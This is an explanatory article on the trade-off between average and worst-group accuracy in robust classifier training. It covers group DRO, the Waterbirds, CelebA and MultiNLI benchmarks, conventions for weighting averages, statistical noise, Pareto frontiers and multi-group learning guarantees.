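# Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy under robust training: how far one is paid for with the other

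## What the two accuracies measure

A machine-learning classifier assigns labels to inputs such as photographs or sentences. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the percentage of test cases it labels correctly. This figure can hide a group of cases that the classifier mostly gets wrong. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard neural network to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person's hair is blond. The network labeled 94.8% of the test photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

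The training data explain most of this. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs, and only 1,387 of them show blond men. About 24% of the women are blond but only about 2% of the men, so a network that takes a male face as evidence against blond hair will seldom be wrong. Blond men are also so rare that labeling all of them correctly would have raised the network's overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

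Robust training methods are designed to raise accuracy on the group where a model is least accurate, but they often lower overall accuracy by a few points. The size of that drop depends partly on how "average accuracy" is defined, which can vary between papers.

### From group accuracies to one number

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function gives each prediction a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and ERM looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

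$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here x is an input and y its correct label. Nothing in the formula refers to groups, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result.

Now divide the test cases into groups, and let A_g be the accuracy on group g alone. Average accuracy is a weighted sum of these group accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is their minimum:

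$$A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g A_g \qquad\qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g$$

The weight p_g is the share of group g in some population, and the weights add up to one. Average accuracy uses each group's share of the training data as its weight unless a different mix is named. A group with a weight of 1% can change the average by at most one percentage point, even if its accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

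Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest average accuracy that any change in the mix of groups could produce, provided that accuracy within each group stays the same. Average accuracy describes one expected mix, which may change after training. If blond men come to make up 30% of the photographs instead of 1%, the new average accuracy is still a weighted average of the same group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them.

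### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) builds that floor into training. Distributionally robust methods in general start from an ambiguity set, the set of possible test distributions against which they protect, and minimize the loss under the worst distribution in the set. (CVaR training, for example, needs no group labels and protects whichever fraction of examples has the highest loss.) In group DRO the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the predefined groups. Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

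$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

where the expectation is the average loss over the training examples of group g.

The formula takes a maximum over single groups, which equals the maximum over all mixtures in the ambiguity set. Suppose four groups have average losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. The loss of any mixture is a weighted average of those four numbers, so it can't exceed 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only when all the weight is on the fourth group. In general, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, or divides it among groups tied for the highest.

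Training keeps a weight q_g for every group alongside the model's parameters. Each step of the basic algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the loss times a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
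4. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by the group's current weight.

Groups with high losses gain weight fastest, so the next changes to the model's parameters mostly reduce those groups' losses. With a step size of 0.1, two equally weighted groups with losses of 2.0 and 0.2 would have weights of about 0.54 and 0.46 after one update each. An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the worst average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and the gradual update let them prove convergence for convex losses. Their version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. It needs a group label for every training example, but the trained model doesn't need labels to make predictions.

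The objective controls average loss on training data, while worst-group accuracy counts correct labels on test data, so improving the first may not improve the second. Large networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves no high-loss group for group DRO to focus on. With default settings, group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group. Group DRO did better than ERM only when regularization was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

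### Three benchmark datasets

Much of the evidence on the trade-off comes from three datasets. Each has a spurious feature, which predicts the label in most of the training data but not in some groups. In CelebA, the label is hair color and the spurious feature is gender.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers often used negation when they wrote contradictions. In the training set, about 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are contradictions, compared with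 30% of the other pairs.

The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), which proposes another robust training method.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 |
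| | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 34,597 |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 6,655 |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 40,496 |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 39,930 |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1,148 |

The worst group is not always the smallest. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), standard models on MultiNLI tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation, even though entailments with a negation are rarer.

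### Groups with and without the label

Each group in the table combines a correct label with an attribute, so accuracy on a group is the recall of that label among examples with that attribute. For example, every member of the group "blond men" has the correct label "blond", so accuracy on the group is the share of blond men that the classifier labels "blond", which is the recall of "blond" among men. Accuracy on non-blond men is likewise the recall of "non-blond" among men. There is a tradeoff between the two, because a classifier that labels men "blond" more readily finds more of the blond men but mislabels more of the others.

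Attribute-only groups are defined without the label, such as all men, or all patients over 75 in a hospital dataset. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, points out that fairness researchers use the term "minimax fairness" for maximizing performance on the worst such group. Groups can also be defined by the label alone, which gives the classical problem of rare classes.

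Whether groups are defined by attribute alone or by label and attribute can change whether a classifier appears to fail. A rule that never calls a man blond is right about 7,535 of the 7,715 men in the CelebA test set, or 97.7%, but it misses all 180 blond men. Someone who checked accuracy by gender would see nothing wrong, while accuracy on the worst label-attribute group, blond men, would be zero. High worst-group accuracy over attribute-only groups therefore does not rule out total failure on a rare class, and results for one kind of group do not carry over to the other.

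### Three averages under one name

Whether the average uses training or test proportions matters little for CelebA and MultiNLI, since their official splits have similar group mixes, but it does matter for Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds test set with each type of bird split equally between the two backgrounds, because a test set with the training mix would have had about 68 waterbirds on land instead of 642, too few for a reliable score. They then weighted the group accuracies by the training mix to recover an ordinary average. A paper that instead reports the fraction of correct answers on the test set gets a different average. A third option is group-balanced accuracy, which gives every group the same weight.

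The following example uses invented group accuracies, roughly like those that standard and robust models reach, and the real Waterbirds group sizes.

| | Standard model | Robust model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99 | 94 | −5 |
| Landbirds on water | 80 | 92 | +12 |
| Waterbirds on land | 65 | 90 | +25 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | 93 | −2 |
| Average, training mix | 97.0 | 93.7 | −3.3 |
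| Average, test mix | 87.4 | 92.7 | +5.3 |
| Average, equal weights | 84.8 | 92.3 | +7.5 |

On Waterbirds, even the sign of the change in average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The same pair of models shows a loss of 3.3 points under one set of weights and gains of 5.3 and 7.5 points under two others.

Papers differ in how they weight groups when computing average accuracy. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) weights each group by its share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) reports average accuracy on the official test set, which, taken literally, weights groups by their share of the test data. In *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) use training weights but also report the unweighted mean because, they say,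 large groups dominate the weighted average. Yang and colleagues call accuracy on a group-balanced dataset "adjusted accuracy". Descriptions of the data can also mislead. *AIM* (2025) describes the Waterbirds test set as equally distributed across the four groups, but it has three and a half times as many landbirds as waterbirds.

A table that mixes these conventions can mislead readers. *HSFM* (2026), which presents a method for retraining the last layer of a classifier, lists a Waterbirds average of 90.21% for ERM and, in the same column, 93.5% for group DRO, taken from earlier work. A reader comparing the two would conclude that group DRO raises the average by more than three points. Sagawa and colleagues also report 93.5% for group DRO, weighted by the training mix, but their ERM model reached 97.0%, so they found a drop of 3.5 points. The 90.21% is probably a test-mix average. Weighting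 by the training mix puts 95% of the weight on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, where standard models rarely err, so it tends to give a figure nearer 97%.

Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data is the best way to measure how much average accuracy robust training loses, at least when the model will face a population like the one that supplied its training data. The Waterbirds population is artificial, so its average is less meaningful in itself than CelebA's, but the weights still stay fixed across models trained on the same data. *HSFM* uses a version of CelebA with most non-blond photographs removed to make the two classes equally common, so its training mix differs greatly from the original.

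### Noise in the minimum

A worst-group score rests on few test cases. If a model labels a fraction A of a group's n test cases correctly, the standard error of that score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

For the blond men, A is 0.411 and n is 180, so the network classified 74 photographs correctly. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 34% to 48%. The average accuracy over all 19,962 test photographs has a standard error of about 0.2 points. For the smallest test groups in Waterbirds (642 images) and MultiNLI (886 pairs), the standard errors are 1.9 and 1.6 points at ERM's worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 65.7%.

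Sagawa and colleagues also trained a second ERM model for CelebA, choosing its settings from a wider search. It scored 47.8% on the worst group, compared with 41.1% for the first model, a difference of twelve photographs. If the two models' errors were independent, that difference would have a standard error of 5.2 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same photographs, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to determine whether the second model is better on the worst group.

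Smaller test sets make this much worse. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared methods for removing spurious features on MultiNLI's official development set, which has only 87 neutral pairs with a negation. One pair therefore changes a single run's score on that group by 1.15 points. With the language model RoBERTa, three methods tied at 77.01% because each averaged 67 correct answers over three training runs. Their 5.75-point lead over ERM amounts to five sentence pairs, and each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points. To avoid this problem, Sagawa and colleagues had pooled and re-split the public data, which gave them 1,148 test pairs in the same group.

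Repeating the training does not remove this noise. *HSFM* reports a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs, and ranks first by 0.1 points. The runs use different random seeds but are tested on the same images. Even for the largest Waterbirds test groups, with 2,255 images each, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the ranking could easily change with a new sample of test images.

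Taking a minimum adds a downward bias on top of the noise, because the lowest of several noisy scores usually underestimates that group's true accuracy. If a model has a true accuracy of 90% on every group and each group has 100 test cases, the lowest measured accuracy will on average be about 87% with four groups, 84% with 16 and 81% with 144. Finer groups can also lower the true minimum. A group's accuracy is a weighted average over its parts, so when an analyst splits it, at least one part must score no higher than the whole. For both reasons, worst-group accuracy over 4 groups is not comparable with worst-group accuracy over 64.

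In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) redrew photographs in various styles, such as those of paintings or clouds, and combined K classes with K styles to make K² groups. In training, each class appeared mostly in one style. As K rose toward 12, worst-group accuracy on several datasets fell close to zero while overall accuracy stayed relatively high. Part of that drop must be real, since twelve classes are harder to tell apart than two. But Mussard and colleagues also attribute the drop to small samples and single unusual groups, and they found that scores near zero made methods hard to tell apart.

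The noise also affects the models, because developers commonly pick training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which in CelebA includes 182 blond men. Mussard and colleagues used a method that trains on the same number of examples from every group, and tried selecting by the average accuracy of the three worst groups instead. On a texture dataset, this produced models with higher worst-group test accuracy when K was 4 or more. At K = 8, even selecting by ordinary accuracy did slightly better than selecting by worst-group accuracy.

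## Why one model may be unable to maximize both

Even if a developer could measure both accuracies without noise, there might be no model that scores highest on both. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on both measures and strictly higher on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. Moving along the frontier raises one accuracy and lowers the other.

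The frontier runs from the model with the highest average accuracy, which ERM is meant to find, to the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, which group DRO is meant to find. If one model is best on both measures, the frontier is a single point and there is no tradeoff. With finite training data, either method may fail to find its intended model.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, draw a related frontier with a separate axis for each group's loss. One model dominates another if no group does worse under it and at least one does better. If groups are compared by accuracy instead of loss, switching to the dominating model raises average accuracy and cannot lower worst-group accuracy, so every model on the frontier for those two measures is also on the group-by-group frontier. A model on the group-by-group frontier may not be on the two-measure frontier,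 because raising one group's accuracy can require lowering another's even when a single model is best on both average and worst-group accuracy.

### Shape and background

Suppose a classifier must use two cues to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common. The background matches the label in 95% of images. The bird's shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time in every group.

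| Rule | Background matches label | Background does not match | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Follow shape, 90% reliable | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Follow shape, 97% reliable | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |

With 90% reliable shapes, neither rule dominates the other. A classifier can also choose between them at random, following the background with probability q and shape otherwise. Its expected accuracies, in percent, are

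$$A_{\text{avg}} = 90 + 5q \qquad\qquad A_{\text{worst}} = 90 - 90q$$

| q | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 91.25 | 67.5 |
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 93.75 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 95 | 0 |

These points lie on a straight line along which worst-group accuracy falls by 18 percentage points for each percentage point gained in average accuracy. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) use randomized models in the same way in *Minimax Group Fairness* to reach every point between two trained models. If two models do worst on different groups, choosing between them by coin toss can give higher worst-group accuracy than either model alone. For example, if one model is 90% accurate on group A and 60% on group B, and the other is 60% accurate on A and 90% on B, the coin toss gives 75% on both.

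No other way of combining the two cues beats the line. When shape and background agree, the classifier should follow them, so the only real choice is what to do when they disagree. In those images the background is right 68% of the time, because a matching background with a misleading shape (0.95 × 0.10) is about twice as common as a misleading background with a matching shape (0.05 × 0.90). Following the background therefore maximizes average accuracy, but it misclassifies every bird on the wrong background.

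If shape becomes 97% reliable, it is right in 63% of the cases where it disagrees with the background, and following it gives both higher average accuracy and higher worst-group accuracy. This is true whenever shape is more than 95% reliable, because it is then more reliable than the background. Birds on matching backgrounds would still be classified more accurately under the background rule, at 100% instead of 97%.

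The 95% threshold depends on which population the average is taken over. In a test set with backgrounds split evenly, as in Waterbirds, the background is right only half the time, so a model that uses shape has higher average and worst-group accuracy even if shape is right only 90% of the time. This may explain why group DRO raised average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered it on CelebA in the earlier results collected in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). On Waterbirds, the average rose from 84.1% to 88.8% and the worst group from 69.1% to 78.6%. On CelebA, the worst group rose from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the average fell from 95.1% to 91.4%. The Waterbirds averages probably use the test mix, so they do not rule out a drop in average accuracy under the training mix.

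The frontier in the example is straight because each cue gives a yes-or-no answer. When a classifier can lean on a cue to varying degrees, the frontier usually curves. Park and colleagues derive a formula for worst-group error that makes this easy to see:

$$\text{error} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}S - \tfrac{1}{2}C\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, C measures how strongly the classifier uses features that separate the classes, and S measures how strongly it uses the spurious feature. In groups where the spurious feature points to the right label, S has a minus sign and reduces the error. Suppose 95% of cases belong to such groups, and a linear classifier turns gradually from a core feature toward an independent spurious one, both with a separation of 3.

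| Turn toward the spurious feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 10° | 95.5 | 88.8 |
| 20° | 96.5 | 81.5 |
| 27° (highest average) | 96.6 | 74.4 |

From the point of highest average accuracy, the first 7 points gained in worst-group accuracy lower average accuracy by about 0.2 points, while the last 4.5 lower it by more than 2 points. A developer facing a similar tradeoff could get most of the worst-group gain with a small part of the total loss in average accuracy.

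### Three premises behind an inherent trade-off

The argument that the trade-off is inherent draws on three premises:

1. The groups need different predictions for the same input.
2. The model cannot tell from the input which group a case belongs to.
3. The model's capacity or its training data is limited.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to create a conflict between groups, even with unlimited data. For example, an image with a waterbird's shape on a land background may show a waterbird, or a landbird with a misleading shape. The two cases need opposite labels, but both cues are the same in each.

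Martinez and colleagues work out what happens when capacity and data are unlimited. Give each group a a weight μ_a and minimize the weighted sum of group losses. For two standard losses (cross-entropy and the Brier score, a squared error on predicted probabilities), the best predictor is

$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_a \mu_a\, p(x\mid a)\, p(y\mid x,a)}{\sum_a \mu_a\, p(x\mid a)}$$

The term p(y|x,a) is the ideal prediction for members of group a with input x. The formula averages these predictions, giving more influence to groups that have larger weights or in which x is more common. Each group's avoidable loss depends on how far this average is from its own ideal prediction.

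Suppose 90% of older patients with a certain X-ray finding have the disease, compared with 50% of younger patients, and the finding is equally common in both groups. If the groups are weighted equally, the model predicts 70%, which is 20 points too low for older patients and 20 points too high for younger ones. One model can fit both groups if the finding indicates the same probability of disease in each, or if the X-ray reveals the patient's age. Martinez and colleagues prove that under either condition, a single model can achieve the lowest possible loss for every group, which they call the "Utopia point". Some groups may still have higher losses than others because their labels are harder to predict.

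### One predictor for every group

The field of multi-group learning studies how to approach that ideal with real data. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, start from a set of benchmark rules H, such as all linear classifiers, and a collection of groups that may overlap. They look for one predictor f whose loss L on every group is close to that of the best benchmark rule for that group:

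$$L(f\mid g) \;\le\; \min_{h\in H} L(h\mid g) + \epsilon \qquad \text{for every group } g$$

A predictor nearly avoids the trade-off if its error on each group is at most ε higher than that of any benchmark rule. Its worst-group error is then at most ε higher than the lowest worst-group error among the benchmark rules. If the groups divide up the population, its average error is also at most ε higher than the lowest average error among those rules.

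The predictor can match two different optima because it need not be one of the benchmark rules. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) also stresses this point. Rothblum and Yona describe two groups that each have an accurate linear classifier, but the classifier for one group fails on the other. No single linear classifier is accurate for both, but if the groups do not overlap, a predictor can check which group an example belongs to and apply that group's classifier.

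Overlapping groups need more care, because someone who belongs to two groups may get conflicting answers from their best rules. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, handle them with an algorithm called PREPEND:

1. Start with the benchmark rule that has the lowest overall training error.
2. Search for a group and a benchmark rule that beats the current predictor on that group by more than a set tolerance.
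3. Put this pair at the front of a list. Cases in the group now get the new rule, and all others get the old predictor.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such pair.

Every addition also lowers the overall training error, so helping a badly served group raises average accuracy rather than reducing it. If a group makes up 5% of the data and its error falls from 40% to 10%, the overall error falls by 1.5 points. A patch for one group can harm another that overlaps with it, and the algorithm may have to return to the second group later. The algorithm must eventually stop, because each round lowers the overall error by at least a fixed amount.

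The guarantee weakens for small groups. For a more complicated algorithm, Tosh and Hsu prove that the excess error on group g shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|H|\,|G|)}{n_g}}$$

where |H| is the number of benchmark rules, |G| the number of groups and n_g the number of training examples from that group. Four times as many examples from a group halve the bound. Adding groups raises it only slowly, but *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid some increase, even with just two benchmark rules. Tosh and Hsu also leave open whether their algorithms can run efficiently on large problems, since these seem to need exhaustive search or complicated optimization.

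The law may bar a model from treating groups differently even when it has the information to tell them apart. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives the example of US lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly read as prohibiting separate models for different demographic groups.

### Groups that include the label

In multi-group learning, Tosh and Hsu define a group as a function of the input, so the input alone must determine who belongs to it. Most benchmarks for worst-group accuracy do not meet this condition. "Patients over 75" is a valid group if the input includes age, but "blond men" generally is not, because membership depends on the correct label, which the predictor is supposed to work out. PREPEND would find a perfect rule for this group, "answer blond", but the predictor could apply it only if it already knew which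 new photographs show blond men.

The two ways to avoid a conflict that Martinez and colleagues identified are therefore the same for these groups. Blond and non-blond men always need different answers, so they can share a model without conflict only if they never share an input, which is also the condition under which a model can tell them apart. The photograph must then determine the label, so a perfect classifier must exist. Wherever some inputs are ambiguous, no single model is best for every label-attribute group. The same model may still maximize both average and worst-group accuracy, as it does when shape is 97% reliable.

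A multi-group guarantee for men as a whole would not protect blond men either, because a classifier that labels every man as not blond is already correct for almost all of them.

Two experiments by Martinez and colleagues fit this account. In one, a neural network used clinical notes to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and outcome. Standard training reached 89.5% accuracy on average and 19.0% on the worst group, while their method reached 76.2% and 72.6%. In the other, logistic regression predicted income, with groups defined only by gender. Their method changed accuracy from 92.3% to 91.9% for women and from 80.5% to 81.0% for men, differences about as large as the variation between data splits. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

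Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris earlier found a related obstacle, which Rothblum and Yona discuss. Some losses combine a group's false positive and false negative rates, which are the error rates on its two label-attribute subgroups. With such a loss, one predictor may be unable to do well on all overlapping groups, even if it is built with complete knowledge of the data. If the two rates count equally, a group's loss is lowest when the predictor labels as positive every member whose chance of being positive exceeds the group's overall rate. Suppose a person with a 40% chance belongs to one group where 10% are positive and another where 70% are. Labeling that person positive lowers the first group's expected loss but raises the second's.

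### Limited capacity and data

A model with limited capacity may be unable to maximize both average and worst-group accuracy even when the input reveals the group, as with the single linear classifier used for two groups. Large neural networks rarely have this problem on their training data, because a network that fits every example is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. With default settings, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM models that reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on the worst group in all three of their datasets.

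The conflict reappeared in CelebA when a strong penalty on large model weights kept the network from fitting all its training data. ERM then reached 95.7% average training accuracy but only 40.4% on the worst group, compared with 95.0% and 93.4% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, with a similar penalty, group DRO had the higher average training accuracy too, at 99.1% against 97.6% for ERM. This can happen because ERM minimizes a loss plus the penalty, not the number of errors. So a model that cannot fit all its training data does not always have to sacrifice one accuracy for the other.

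A model that fits its training data perfectly maximizes both average and worst-group accuracy on that data, but not necessarily on new data. The default CelebA model had largely memorized its training photographs of blond men, since it classified almost all of them correctly but misclassified most new ones. This drop in accuracy is largest for small groups. Even with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points from training to test data for the smallest group but by only 1.0 point for the largest.

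Some of these losses may come from limited data rather than from a trade-off. Fallah and colleagues analyze a linear model that must serve two groups and show that it generally falls short of the frontier point the developer was aiming for when it is estimated from limited data. More data can then reduce the weighted sum of the two groups' errors. Limited data can also raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so that the model weights the groups differently than the developer chose. In their analysis, the gap shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. When the groups differ greatly and the developer does not know how their features are distributed, they advise collecting similar amounts of data from each, even if one group matters more to the developer.

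If average and worst-group accuracy conflict in the population itself, more data from the same source will not remove the conflict. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove that this kind of conflict can arise in linear regression. In their setting, a spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and the amount of noise can change between training and deployment. Adding the feature reduces error on the training distribution but increases error at deployment if the noise changes enough.

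Suppose the reliable features leave an error variance of 1, and the spurious feature has a noise variance of 0.25 in training. The best combination gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.8, which cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2. If the noise variance rises to 4 after training, the same model has an error of 2.6, whereas ignoring the spurious feature would have kept the error at 1. These figures assume unlimited training data, so the higher error does not come from poor estimation.

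Teney and colleagues also observed a trade-off on Waterbirds, both between training methods and between stages of a single training run. But they warn against treating the best models in an experiment as a limit on what is possible. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumors, they found a similar trade-off among their own models, but other methods that build in more knowledge of the task beat those models' highest score on each measure. A measured trade-off therefore describes a particular set of models and training methods, and methods with better information can do better on both measures.

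### Minimax models that waste accuracy

A model with the highest worst-group accuracy may not be on the frontier, because worst-group accuracy doesn't measure how well the model does on the other groups. The three invented models below have the same worst-group accuracy, and we assume that no available model has a higher one.

| Model | Group 1 (10% of cases) | Group 2 (20%) | Group 3 (70%) | Worst group | Average |
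|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 95 | 70 | 87.9 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 88 | 70 | 85.6 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 88 | 70 | 82.6 |

Model C is less accurate than A on two groups and more accurate on none. A method that optimizes only worst-group accuracy would not favor A over C, and a developer who ended up with C would overstate by 5.3 points how much average accuracy must be given up. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) calls a model "weakly Pareto optimal" when no other model improves every group at once. Every minimax model, whose highest group loss is as low as possible, meets this standard, because a model that improved every group would also lower the highest loss. Models like C can meet it too, because A improves on C in only two groups.

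Martinez and colleagues rule out such waste by defining a minimax Pareto fair model as one with the lowest worst-group loss among the models on the group-by-group frontier. This definition excludes C but allows both A and B. Diana and colleagues, in *Minimax Group Fairness*, choose the minimax model with the lowest overall error, which is A.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, object that this does nothing more for disadvantaged groups once the worst group's error has been minimized. They propose minimizing the highest group error first, then the second highest, and so on, which leads to B. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the same ordering to each group's relative improvement instead of its error.

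The ordering can be unstable. Suppose, in an example adapted from *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, that one model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% on three groups, and another has 51%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule picks the first model. If an estimation error raises the limit on the highest error to 50.5%, the rule can mix the two models equally, which gives errors of 50.5%, 25% and 25%. The half-point increase in the limit has raised the third group's error from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues therefore use an approximate definition that allows for estimation errors.

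Training a model to have equal error on all groups can make it less accurate for every group than minimax training, which minimizes the highest group error. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will be arrested again, the minimax model in *Minimax Group Fairness* had group errors between about 29.5% and 32.5%. A model trained to equalize the errors had 38% to 39% on every group.

A developer who does not need the highest possible worst-group accuracy can use the relaxed problem from the same work. It sets a limit γ on every group's error and minimizes the overall error within that limit:

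$$\min_h \; \text{error}(h) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{error}_k(h) \le \gamma \;\text{ for every group } k$$

The algorithm retrains the model repeatedly. After each round, it adds weight to groups above the limit and removes extra weight from those below it. For each prediction, the final model uses one of the trained models, chosen at random. Repeating the procedure with different limits traces the whole frontier.

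The shape-and-background example shows why the random choice matters. ERM gives 95% of the weight to images with matching backgrounds and follows the background. Once that share drops below 90%, following shape gives the higher weighted accuracy, so the best rule switches from one end of the line to the other. At exactly 90%, every point on the line has the same weighted accuracy, so reweighting alone cannot determine which to use. If the developer instead limits group error by requiring 80% accuracy on every group, the best classifier follows the background one time in nine and averages 90.6%.

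Diana and colleagues traced such a curve for COMPAS by varying a limit on each group's false positive rate. Without a limit, the highest group rate was about 37%. With a limit of zero, which a model can meet by predicting that nobody will be arrested again, the overall error was 44%. Raising the limit to 5% reduced the overall error to 39%.

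## How much average accuracy robust training costs

To measure how much robust training lowers average accuracy, researchers train a standard model and a robust model on the same data and subtract the robust model's average accuracy from the standard model's. On the common benchmarks, group DRO usually lowers average accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points and raises worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points. These figures depend heavily on the standard model used as the baseline, and a weak one can make the drop in average accuracy disappear.

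### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues started from two pretrained networks: ResNet-50, an image classifier, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, for MultiNLI. They trained each with ERM and with group DRO under three levels of regularization:

- **Standard:** default settings, with 300 passes over the Waterbirds training data, 50 over CelebA and 20 over MultiNLI.
- **Strong L2 penalty:** a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default for CelebA. Stronger penalties did not help BERT.
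- **Early stopping:** default settings, but only one pass over the image datasets and three over MultiNLI.

These are the test accuracies, with Waterbirds averages weighted by the training mix.

| Regularization | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
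| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly under standard regularization. That is true of CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher, a difference of more than six standard errors, and its average accuracy was no lower.

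### The cost against two baselines

Larger gains required stronger regularization, which also changes how well ERM does. The robust model can therefore be compared with an ERM model that has either the same regularization or default settings.

| Group DRO model | Change from ERM with the same regularization | Change from ERM with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | +0.9 | −0.7 |
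| CelebA, strong penalty | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| CelebA, early stopping | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | −1.4 | −1.1 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO with a strong penalty scores 0.7 points lower on average than the default ERM model. That difference is only about two standard errors, since Sagawa and colleagues put the standard error of their Waterbirds averages at 0.2 to 0.3 points. Group DRO scores 0.9 points higher than ERM when both have strong penalties, but ERM with the strong penalty is a poor baseline. It scored 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group, while a classifier that used only the background would score 95.0% and 0%, so it had learned little beyond the background.

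On CelebA, the strong penalty raised ERM's average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8%. Group DRO's average accuracy is therefore 2.3 points lower than that of ERM with the strong penalty, and 1.3 points lower than that of default ERM.

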